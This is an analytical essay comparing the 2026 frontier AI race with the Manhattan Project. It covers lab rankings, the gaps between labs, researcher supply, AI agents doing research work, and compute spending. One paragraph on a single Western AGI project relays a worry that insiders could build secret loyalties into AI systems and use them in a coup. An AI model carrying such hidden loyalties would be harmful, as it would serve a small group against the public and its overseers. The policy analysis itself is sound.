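Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, combines its results into a single score out of 100, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one test, models produce documents for simulated business projects that last several weeks. In another, they change the code of real open-source programs. The index mainly tests English text,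 and the company measures speech and visual reasoning separately.

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis's *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google was probably close behind. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis's index, gave Gemini 4 Carbon 59.4 points but did not list the index version. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 in Artificial Analysis's November results, which did not include the stronger Muse Wonder Full.

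ARC-AGI-3 is a narrower test, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) describes as measuring how efficiently AI agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. On its standard setup, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to two November 2026 posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so part of the gap on the standard test may come from the setup. The nine-point gap is also small compared with the gains since the test came out in March, when frontier models scored under 1%.

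The number of labs at the frontier depends on the standard used. Three American labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) meet a strict one, which matches Gul's count. A looser one adds Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The group also changes quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on the index in early June 2026, but that six labs did by mid-July, two of them Chinese. The three best models came from three different labs and were within three points of each other. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two labs had been at the frontier.

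Some of that closeness came from the test. Artificial Analysis revises the index as models improve, and Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed. Three of July's models also have scores on version 4.3, which used harder tests:

| Model | Lab | Score in July 2026 | Score on version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | 50 |
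| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 | 47 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 51 | 34 |

The version 4.3 scores come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of that version, except the Chinese model's, which comes from its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*. The models had not changed between versions, but Z.ai's gap with Anthropic grew from 9 points to 16, while OpenAI's grew only from 1 to 3. The earlier version's easier tests evidently made the Chinese model look closer to the two American leaders than it was.

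How many months a lab takes to catch up matters most for the pace of the field. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on Artificial Analysis' index on June 9, five points ahead of OpenAI's best model. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol was within a point of it, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, was clearly ahead. OpenAI therefore took between one and three months to match Anthropic's June model. But on September 9 Astra only tied with the newer Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's score as 57 on the current version of the index, which put it eight points behind the leader by late November.

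The Chinese companies are further back. In October 2026 the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. This comparison covers only cybersecurity, and the gap may be smaller in other skills.

### What a rival does to a delay

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose that only one program in the world is working on a technology and that it would succeed in month 12. If its core team is absent for six months and the work stops until the team returns, the technology arrives six months late, in month 18.

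If there is also a rival on course to succeed in month 15, the first program still finishes in month 18, but the technology arrives in month 15, only three months late. The company that lost its team goes from three months ahead to three months behind. If the team had been away for just two months, its company would still have finished first, in month 14, and the technology would have arrived two months late.

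The delay to the field is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

*field delay = min(leader's delay, gap to the next lab)*

The gap between the leading lab and its nearest rival limits how much any one team can matter. OpenAI and Anthropic are one to three months apart, so permanently losing the leader's whole research staff would set the field back by at most one to three months, provided the other lab carried on as before. Researchers who leave a lab also rarely leave the field. If a rival hires them, as Meta tried to do on a large scale in 2025, that rival may speed up, and the field loses even less.

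In the summer of 2026, Google fell behind while the field kept advancing. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. It had still not appeared in early September, when Google's best model ranked tenth on the index and Meta's chief AI officer posted "gemini who?", according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Google seventh among labs that week. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI released new leading models. By the end of October, Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon and was near the top again.

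Google was not in the lead before its delay, so under the rule the field should have lost nothing, and the index shows no obvious loss. There may still have been one, because a strong Gemini in June might have pushed the others to release better models sooner.

During the war, the United States had no second atomic bomb program that could overtake Lyman Briggs's committee. When Briggs left the MAUD report in a file, the whole national effort stalled until Oliphant arrived from Britain.

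### How far followers depend on the leader

The rule assumes that the second lab would have made the same progress by itself. A lab that mainly copies the leader would not.

In the same illustration, the leader stops for six months, and the rival, three months behind, spends the first three reaching the point where the leader stopped. If it can then keep its old speed without a leader to follow, it makes three months of new progress before the leader's team returns, and the field is delayed by three months, which matches the rule. At half that speed, it makes a month and a half of new progress, and the delay is four and a half months. A rival that can only copy makes no new progress, and the field loses the full six months. The rule therefore gives the minimum delay, and the more the rival depends on the leader, the closer the delay comes to the six months that a sole program would lose.

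Wartime programs depended on each other, sometimes for a single fact. For two years American physicists considered only a uranium bomb that used slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more readily. Such a bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the uranium could react. The British told them about the problem and the solution, which was to use fast neutrons. Soviet physicists had worked this out themselves, but for reactors they considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, and calculated that it would need enriched uranium. In 1943 Soviet spies learned that the Americans and British were designing reactors for natural uranium. The physicists then tried other arrangements and almost immediately found the efficient one, a lattice of uranium lumps spaced through the moderator.

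The Soviets had the ability to find the lattice, since they did so as soon as they knew an answer existed, but they had spent about three years not looking for it. A follower capable of nearly all the work can therefore still lose years for lack of a hint.

The timing of releases suggests that the top American labs work fairly independently. In July 2026 SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all released frontier models within eight days. Building and testing such a model takes months, so none of them could have copied the others' finished products. Anthropic and OpenAI also found cryptographic weaknesses separately. But the labs draw on the same published research and hire each other's staff, so a new idea from one could have reached the others long before July.

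There is more reason to suspect that the Chinese labs depend on the American leaders. If OpenAI was right about distillation, American models helped DeepSeek develop R1 as quickly as it did. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company with less money for failed experiments gains more from knowing which approach has already worked. A gap of six or seven months therefore probably understates how long the Chinese labs would take to replace the leaders.

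The rule also assumes that delays affect one lab at a time. A chip shortage or a government order to halt training could delay every lab at once, and then a close second would be no help.

### The argument over one Western project

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google merged into one project, the next lab would be some way behind, perhaps as far as the Chinese companies are. If that gap were six months, losing the core team for six months would delay the whole field by six months, as it would have in 1944. Aschenbrenner's plan to put a few hundred researchers in one secure place would therefore help make it true that a few hundred researchers set the pace.

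The best reason to accept that dependence is that a merged project might be faster, safer or both. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the case in detail in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and gives three main benefits. The labs would no longer race each other, so they would have less reason to neglect safety. They could pool their compute, which might widen the American lead over China, and a country with a long lead can pause without falling behind when its models become dangerous. Security would also improve, because there would be fewer systems to defend and more government help in defending them.

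Forethought doubts how large these benefits would be. China might answer a merger with one of its own, and if it centralised more efficiently, the American lead could shrink. China might also try harder to steal the models, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to slow the project. A larger bureaucracy and fewer independent ideas could offset the gain from pooled compute. A government that justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause later, however long its lead.

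In Forethought's analysis, the main drawback of a single project is concentrated power. Competing labs have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they have to sell good models to the public to stay in business. A sole project could keep its best models for itself. It would also be more closely tied to the government, and Forethought worries that a small group could build secret loyalties into the project's systems and use them in a coup. A charter could set up checks and balances, but the project could survive without them, so its leaders could drop them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably be harmful overall, but that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects.

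Forethought's view of the alternative now seems a little optimistic. It thought regulating the worst effects of racing between Western labs was "pretty feasible", but the accord of September 2026 left the companies to police themselves. If governments won't regulate several labs, the case for merging them gets stronger. But a government that can't write rules for companies may not run a giant project well either, and Briggs's committee is an example of a government project that was run badly.

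The bomb's history gives mixed evidence on lost diversity. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all tried to separate uranium with centrifuges, which spin a gas so that the heavier atoms move outward, and all three gave up. After the war, small American and Soviet teams got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes, and they were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord blames the wartime failure on teams that settled too early on a basic design and then only adjusted it. A single owner can easily make that mistake, but in this case three countries made it. Competing AI labs might too, because they mostly build similar models by similar methods, and a company that tries something very different risks falling behind.

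Some people favour planning for a merger because they expect one anyway, as training becomes too expensive for more than one project. Forethought replies that if total revenue is more than double one project's training cost, two companies could each cover their costs with half the market. Rising costs could reduce the number of labs and still leave more than one. So far the number has grown, as the summer of 2026 showed.

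Forethought also suggests a compromise in which a central project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the expensive first stage when a model learns from a huge amount of data. The project would then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies to adapt and sell. Customers would still have a choice of suppliers, and the West would avoid duplicating its largest training runs. But the pre-training team would have no close rival at home, so its talent and mistakes would matter much more to the field than any one team's do now.

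## The supply of trained scientists then and now

When a leading team stops work, the field loses less if the team has a close rival. The team's employer can also limit the loss if it can find replacements who are nearly as good. The Manhattan Project had few such replacements available.

### How many scientists worked on the bomb

Nobody knows exactly how many scientists worked on the project, because it never took a careful census. The best figure is an estimate that the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a nonprofit devoted to the project's history, gave Ord privately: between 6,000 and 10,000 across the country, with roughly a third to a half of them at Los Alamos, or 2,000 to 5,000. The count also depends on how one distinguishes scientists from engineers and from graduate students who left university early.

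About 500,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at one time or another, and only 1 or 2 percent of them were scientists. All the scientific work, theoretical and practical, took about 8 percent of the money, so Groves could have paid for many more scientists if there had been more to hire.

The war was too short to train new research physicists. They needed a first degree and then a doctorate, which usually took seven years or more, but only six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima. The Manhattan Project could pull graduate students out of their courses, and the Army sent it soldiers with technical training, but neither measure produced more senior physicists.

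The bomb project also had to compete for existing physicists with radar research, which was useful right away. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, the main American center for this work, opened in 1940, two years before Groves took charge of the bomb project. It eventually employed nearly 4,000 people. Los Alamos recruited several of its leading physicists from the laboratory, including Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

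### The refugees from Nazi Germany

No country could train physicists quickly, so the fastest way to gain them was to take in those another country had driven out. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of state employees, including university professors, who had a Jewish grandparent or opposed the party. According to *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (Physics Today, 2018), German universities dismissed 15 percent of their physicists, who accounted for 64 percent of all citations to German physics. The average dismissed physicist therefore had about ten times as many citations as the average physicist who kept a post. A few very famous people, such as Einstein, probably account for much of the difference.

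Physics Today also traced where the physicists went, using a 1936 list that an association of exiled German scholars had compiled to help them find jobs. Of the 126 whose first destination it could establish, 36 went to Britain and 30 to the United States, so just over half went to the two countries that later worked on the bomb together. The list includes Bethe, Szilard and Teller.

Some refugee scientists, including Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham, were free to work on the bomb because they could not join Britain's secret radar work. In February 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, and their memorandum led to the British program.

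The United States was a good place for the refugee scientists to work. Ord points to its existing network of well-funded universities, and Martin and Halina note that the newcomers joined an energetic young generation of American physicists. A country with money but no physics research of its own would have gained much less from them.

The exodus's effect on the German bomb project is harder to judge. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, estimates that the project had little more than 70 to 100 scientists, spread across universities and research institutes. Most of its leaders used it to keep young scientists away from the front. Yet Kant judges that in the spring of 1942 German reactor research was about as advanced as the American and British work. Military leaders had by then concluded that a bomb would not be ready during the war, and they ended their commitment.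 A hundred scientists were apparently enough to keep up while the work was mostly research. Building a bomb would have required far more people, but Germany's leaders decided against trying before a lack of scientists could prevent it.

### Counting AI researchers

There is no agreed definition of an AI researcher, and counts vary enormously. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives one of the broadest, estimating that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. This count excludes people who only use AI tools at work but includes those who fine-tune and deploy existing models, many of whom have never tried to improve on the best models.

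Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a narrower definition. It counts people by what they have produced, such as papers, patents and models, and finds 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. India and Germany follow with about 50,000 each. The 21 countries in its ranking, which excludes China, have about 523,000 in total.

The best evidence on China comes from NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI research conferences. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* studied a large sample of the 25,677 people who wrote papers for the 2025 conference. It found that 41% worked in China, up from 27% in 2022, and 34% worked in the United States, down from 46%.

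Secrecy may explain some of that change. Google was the top institution at the conference in 2022, and Peking University was in 2025. Between those years, Google DeepMind began to hold back some of its papers. American researchers whose employers forbid publication drop out of the count, much as American physicists stopped appearing in the journals in 1940.

Few of these people work at frontier AI labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British company Zeki Data counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies in August 2026. Zeki left out managers, interns and non-technical staff, and it may have missed people because it relied on public information. Its count is the closest match to the wartime estimate and is between two and three and a half times as large.

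A lab's total headcount would be a poor substitute for a count of its scientists. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up only 12% of the jobs Anthropic was advertising in March 2026, and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI.

Far fewer people have run a frontier training project. Nolan calls this group "relatively small", and nobody seems to have published a count, but DeepSeek's staff can be used for a rough estimate. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, found 223 authors on the company's five main technical papers. In a companion study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart (2025) identified a "key team" of 31. If ten companies had teams of that size, about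 2,200 people would have had some part in such a project, and about 300 would have been at the center of one. American labs are bigger, so the true numbers are probably higher. Still, 300 is close to Aschenbrenner's "few hundred researchers". The supply of AI researchers can therefore be far larger than the wartime supply of physicists even if the innermost group is about as small as people say.

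### What a larger pool does to the top 100

Whether a field with 200,000 researchers can spare its best 100 more easily than a field with 8,000 depends on how ability is distributed.

Suppose the top 100 people leave a pool of 8,000, roughly the size of the Manhattan Project's scientific staff, and the top 100 leave a pool of 200,000, roughly the number of AI authors and inventors in the United States. Assume ability follows the same distribution in both pools.

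If that distribution is a normal curve, the bell shape that describes people's heights, the highest values get closer together as the pool grows. The gap between the best person and the hundredth is about 1.6 standard deviations in the pool of 8,000 and about 1.25 in the pool of 200,000. (About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) Replacements drawn from the larger pool are therefore closer to the people they replace.

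A power law describes a world in which a few people tower over the rest. With an exponent of 2, only a quarter as many people reach twice any given level, and a ninth as many reach three times that level. In a pool of *N* people, the ability of the person ranked *k* is then roughly

*ability = constant × √(N / k)*

The value for rank 1 divided by the value for rank 100 is √100, or 10. *N* cancels out, so the best person is about ten times as able as the hundredth whether the pool has 8,000 people or 200,000.

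The larger pool does have one advantage under either distribution. After the departures, its best remaining person would still rank about fifth in the smaller pool, because the larger pool's top 100 are one person in 2,000, and a pool of 8,000 would contain only about four people that good. But this assumes that average ability is the same in both pools. The Manhattan Project picked its scientists for a difficult job, while Stanford HAI's count includes people who apply AI to medical images or factory equipment, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

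Nobody has measured which curve fits AI researchers. Citations look much more like a power law, as the figures for German physicists suggest, but they exaggerate differences in ability because papers that are already well known attract more attention. One reason to expect large real differences is that a researcher has to choose a good problem, find a method and make it work, and someone slightly better at each will come out well ahead if the advantages multiply. I would guess the truth is between the two curves, in which case the size of the field makes its best people easier to replace, but by less than the headcounts suggest.

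### Routes into AI research

The supply of AI researchers can also grow during the work, because many people do it without a doctorate, although having one helps. Stanford HAI found that 42% of the American authors and inventors it counted had a doctorate, 34% had a master's degree and about 13% had only a bachelor's.

Mathematicians already know the probability theory and linear algebra behind the models. Physicists are used to running large computations and looking for simple laws in noisy results. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, for example, was a theoretical physicist before helping to show in 2020 how predictably language models improve with more data and compute. Software engineers know how to keep thousands of machines working on one task, as a large training run requires. All of them can read the published research, study the internals of an open-weight model and practise on rented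 chips, whereas a physicist in 1943 had no way to practise on plutonium without joining a secret program.

It is uncertain how long the switch to AI research takes. OpenAI has run six-month residencies for people from other fields, which suggests it expects talented newcomers to become useful within months. Learning to produce original results surely takes longer, but even three years would be less than half the time a physicist needed in 1939.

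The labs have hired quickly. According to Zeki's figures in Nolan, the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI since 2022 and by 152% a year at Anthropic. If those average rates still hold, about half of OpenAI's research staff and three fifths of Anthropic's joined within the past year. Some of them came from other labs and so didn't add to the world's supply, but Zeki found that hiring for such jobs was also growing across the sector, by 23% a year.

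### What DeepSeek's staff show

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a country training its own AI researchers. Zegart and Johnston found that nearly all of the 223 researchers named on its papers had studied or trained in China, and that more than half had never left the country to study or work. About a quarter had some experience in the United States, and most of them had returned to China.

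The 31 people on DeepSeek's key team averaged more than 1,500 citations each, according to Johnston and Zegart. This contradicts the popular story after R1 appeared that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced young graduates.

Johnston and Zegart (2026) updated their work in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* and found that 70.3% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them also returned. The 80 with any American affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations. So China can train most of a team like this at home, but American universities and laboratories may have contributed more to DeepSeek than the number of people who went there suggests.

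DeepSeek's example shows that a team can follow the leading American labs closely without hiring most of its people from them, so guarding a few hundred Americans may not be enough to control the technology. It does not show that Chinese researchers could have reached the frontier first, since they had American work to follow.

More people are available for such teams than before, but AI researchers are now collecting in two rival countries. In the Carnegie Endowment's NeurIPS samples, 69% of Chinese-educated researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. The United States still gains more researchers than it loses, but Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Either country is therefore less likely to hold nearly all the best people, whereas migration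 in the 1930s concentrated nuclear physicists in the countries that would build the bomb together.

### The shortage of experience with the largest runs

A skeptic can accept all these numbers but object that they cover the wrong people. Hundreds of thousands of researchers can train a small model, but very few have had to rescue a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips, which takes tacit knowledge that papers cannot teach.

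Few places can teach research judgement. Researchers develop it by trying things and seeing which ones fail, so a lab with few chips gives its staff fewer chances to learn. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. The five main American labs formed the frontier of AI compute in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

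I think the skeptic is right that this experience is scarce, and that is the best reason to take the claim about a few hundred people seriously. But it is scarce for a different reason than physicists were in 1943. The supply is limited by the number of places where people can practise, which a company can increase by buying chips, whereas no wartime government could increase the number of experienced physicists by spending more. Five labs can pass the experience on instead of one program, and more people gain it with every large run. DeepSeek, which was not among the five, still built a strong team.

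### AI agents as research labour

Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI labs can also assign work to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. The best public evidence on how much research these agents do comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

Until June 2026, AI agents at OpenAI worked fewer hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Epoch AI estimated in October that this usage was doubling roughly every month, so the August ratio is probably far out of date.

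An hour of an agent's work is not equal to an hour of a researcher's, though, and hours measure effort rather than results. OpenAI says its agents have reached the level of a "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

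Agents mostly write code for research and its supporting systems, but they increasingly monitor training runs and give technical help. High-level planning is a tiny share of the text they produce. That probably understates their part in planning, since a decision to try something takes a sentence and the code to try it can take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

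This division of work limits how much agents can speed up research. Suppose people have to do a fifth of the work at the old speed while agents finish the rest instantly. The whole job then goes at most five times faster, however many agents the lab adds. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company had also acquired much more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

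AI agents may also ease the shortage of experience. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Questions in a main technical support channel also declined. New researchers can evidently now get some of the help from agents that they once needed from veterans. This evidence is one lab's account of itself, and it concerns fixing broken experiments, which is easier than knowing which experiments to run.

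The claim about elite groups depends heavily on whether people keep the job of choosing what to try. If they do, each top researcher will direct more labour, and losing one will hurt a lab more. If agents take over that job too, the few hundred people will matter less, since a lab keeps its agents when its researchers leave. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. It also warns that compute may limit research more as other bottlenecks ease, and a lab can add agents only if it has the chips to run them.

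## Making uranium and buying computing power

The Manhattan Project spent most of its money and labour on producing uranium-235 and plutonium, which were even scarcer than the physicists it needed. Nobody sold either material, so the project had to build an industry to make them. AI labs depend just as heavily on computing power, but they can buy it.

### Where the money and labour went

The US program spent about $1.83 billion through August 1945. According to Ord, about four fifths of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that made fissile material. The table's second column uses Ord's figures. *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), separates spending on plant, probably construction and other one-off costs, from the daily cost of operations, and the last column uses those figures.

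| Part of the program | Share of total cost | Portion of its cost that went on plant |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mostly uranium separation) | 60% | 74% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 20% | 87% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 91% |
| Air Force bombers and training | 4% | not given |
| Overhead and heavy water | 3% | 60% |

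The think tank Brookings puts Oak Ridge's share slightly higher, at 63 percent, because it leaves out the Air Force's costs. The gaseous diffusion plant alone cost $512 million, almost seven times as much as Los Alamos.

The workforce was just as lopsided, with about two thirds of all the labour going into construction. The project grew from hardly any employees in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in June 1944. According to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), construction crews lost an average of 20 percent of their workers every month at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge. Some workers fell ill or found better jobs, and managers fired others for not turning up. Because of this turnover, about 500,000 people had to pass through the project to keep 125,000 jobs filled.

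Groves could replace a fifth of a construction crew every month and still finish the plant, but he could not have replaced senior physicists at that rate. The factories were essential too, as Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945: "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein similarly argues that German scientists' mistakes mattered less than their project's failure to get beyond the laboratory to industrial production.

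The idea that a few hundred exceptional scientists set the pace fits the plutonium bomb better than the uranium bomb. Los Alamos had the uranium bomb's design ready months before Oak Ridge had made enough uranium to fill it, so the factories determined when that bomb would be finished. The problem of implosion delayed the plutonium bomb at least as much as the supply of plutonium did.

### Why nobody could buy uranium-235

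Chemists usually separate substances by finding a reaction that affects one and not the other. That doesn't work for uranium-235 and uranium-238, because an atom's chemistry depends almost entirely on its electrons and both kinds have 92. The only difference is that uranium-238 has three more neutrons, which make it about 1.3 percent heavier.

Gaseous diffusion shows how little a plant had to work with. The gas was uranium hexafluoride, in which each uranium atom carries six fluorine atoms. The fluorine adds the same weight to both kinds of molecule, so the difference in mass falls below 1 percent. Lighter molecules move slightly faster and reach the holes in a barrier slightly more often. Since a molecule's average speed depends on the square root of its mass, the most that one barrier can do is multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by

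*√(352 / 349) ≈ 1.0043*

where 352 and 349 are the masses of the two molecules. Going from natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 means raising that ratio about 1,250 times. Even with perfect barriers, the gas would have to pass through about 1,660 of them in a row. Real barriers did worse, and at every stage the plant had to send much of the gas back for another attempt. The pumps therefore moved far more uranium than ever came out as product. The gas is also very corrosive, so ordinary pumps and pipes would not do.

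Before the war, scientists had separated only traces of uranium-235, and Glenn Seaborg's team did not isolate plutonium until early 1941. No company had either material to sell, and a government that made some during the war would almost certainly not have sold it.

Natural uranium was easier to get, although the Soviet Union and Japan were short of it. Uranium that the Soviets captured in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore, but Ord thinks this control could not have lasted, because low-grade ore is too common. A country with ore still needed something like Oak Ridge or Hanford to turn it into bomb material.

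Below a certain quantity of fissile material, called the critical mass, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. A country with half the material its simplest bomb design needs can't build that design. An AI company with half its rival's compute, however, can still train a useful model, and may beat the rival if its methods are better.

### How AI companies get compute

Most AI labs don't make chips. Nvidia designs many of the chips they use, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. Google designs its own, called TPUs, with help from the American company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. That was twice the computing power Broadcom had shipped in the previous quarter.

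A lab can buy chips and install them in its own data center, or rent them from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Renting costs more over several years, but it lets a lab grow very quickly without having to find land, electricity or a construction crew. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. That is a yearly rate of close to $40 billion, about ninety times the 2023 figure.

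Elon Musk's xAI shows how fast a new company can enter the field. Musk announced it in July 2023, and it presented its first model that November. In 2024 it turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis into a data center with 100,000 H100 chips, which the company said took 122 days. In February 2025, 19 months after Musk's announcement, it released Grok 3, which was trained largely at that site and went to the top of Arena's ranking. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $2.5 billion to $3 billion, and xAI raised about $12 billion from investors during 2024.

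Few founders could raise that much in a year, so xAI doesn't show that the frontier is open to everyone. But it started with no chips or data center and reached the frontier in about half the time between Groves's appointment and Hiroshima. Nobody, however rich, could have entered the bomb race that way in 1943.

### Limits on buying compute

A company with money can't always buy chips immediately. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the fast memory used with them. A new chip factory takes years to build. When chips are scarce, suppliers must choose among customers, and a large company that ordered early has an advantage over a newcomer with the same amount of cash.

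Even the largest buyers of computing power run into delays. Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

Electricity is another limit. A large data center can use as much power as a city, and connecting one to the grid can take years. Companies can sometimes avoid the wait by generating their own power, but this costs more. xAI did this in Memphis by running gas turbines next to its data center, and neighbours complained about air pollution.

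For Chinese companies, the main obstacle is political. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. (In June 2026 it also used export controls to make an American lab withdraw two models.) Chinese companies can use domestic chips or rent foreign ones abroad, but they still have much less computing power. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of computing power for AI, at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%.

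The fourth condition for an elite group's importance was that only a state could make the material. This no longer holds for American labs, which get compute from companies. It partly holds for Chinese labs, because a foreign government can restrict their access to the best chips. Those restrictions probably protect the American lead, but they protect several American labs at once, so a Chinese competitor's chip shortage doesn't make a scientist at any one of them harder to replace.

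### The spending compared

At its peak in 1944, the US program cost about 0.4% of the country's economic output. American output is now roughly $32 trillion a year, so the same share would be about $130 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend five to six times that on capital investments in 2026, or $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier.

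The whole US program cost about 0.75% of one year's economic output. The same share of output today would be $240 billion, which the four companies spend in four months at their average rate for 2026. Adjusted only for inflation, the bomb cost about $40 billion, which the four companies spent in less than three weeks of the third quarter.

However, this comparison is between one weapons program and four companies' total capital budgets, which include warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and data centers used to answer customers' questions. Much of the money is also spent on facilities outside the United States. But the total leaves out other companies that build AI data centers.

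It is fairer to compare the bomb program with a single AI company. Anthropic's annualized spending on compute roughly equals the program's entire inflation-adjusted cost, but as a share of the economy it is only about a third of the program's spending in 1944.

In 2019, Martin and Halina thought worldwide AI investment might reach the scale of the Manhattan Project, but only over several decades. Seven years later, a single company had reached that scale in inflation-adjusted dollars.

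They also thought only a wealthy state could supply so much money, and probably only in wartime. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to Segal, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

The bomb's cost was also modest for its time. Ord calculates that it equalled nine days of American war spending, so Groves's project could grow without forcing the government to give up much else. The technology companies, by contrast, are staking a large part of their business on AI.

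### Better methods and more chips

During the war, a better design could yield more bombs from the same amount of fissile material. After the first test explosion in July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium meant for the gun-type bomb in several implosion bombs. Groves refused because he didn't want to wait, as Wellerstein recounts in a reply to a reader, even though the change could have saved Oak Ridge a great deal of work.

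In AI, the equivalent is algorithmic progress, better methods that give the same capability for less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Outside estimates had usually been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

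A rough calculation shows how both can be true. During training, an H100 might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $175 million at $2.50 an hour. Anthropic spends more than that on compute every two days. Training a model with a known method is therefore cheap compared with the rest of a lab's computing, which includes the experiments that find the method and serving customers.

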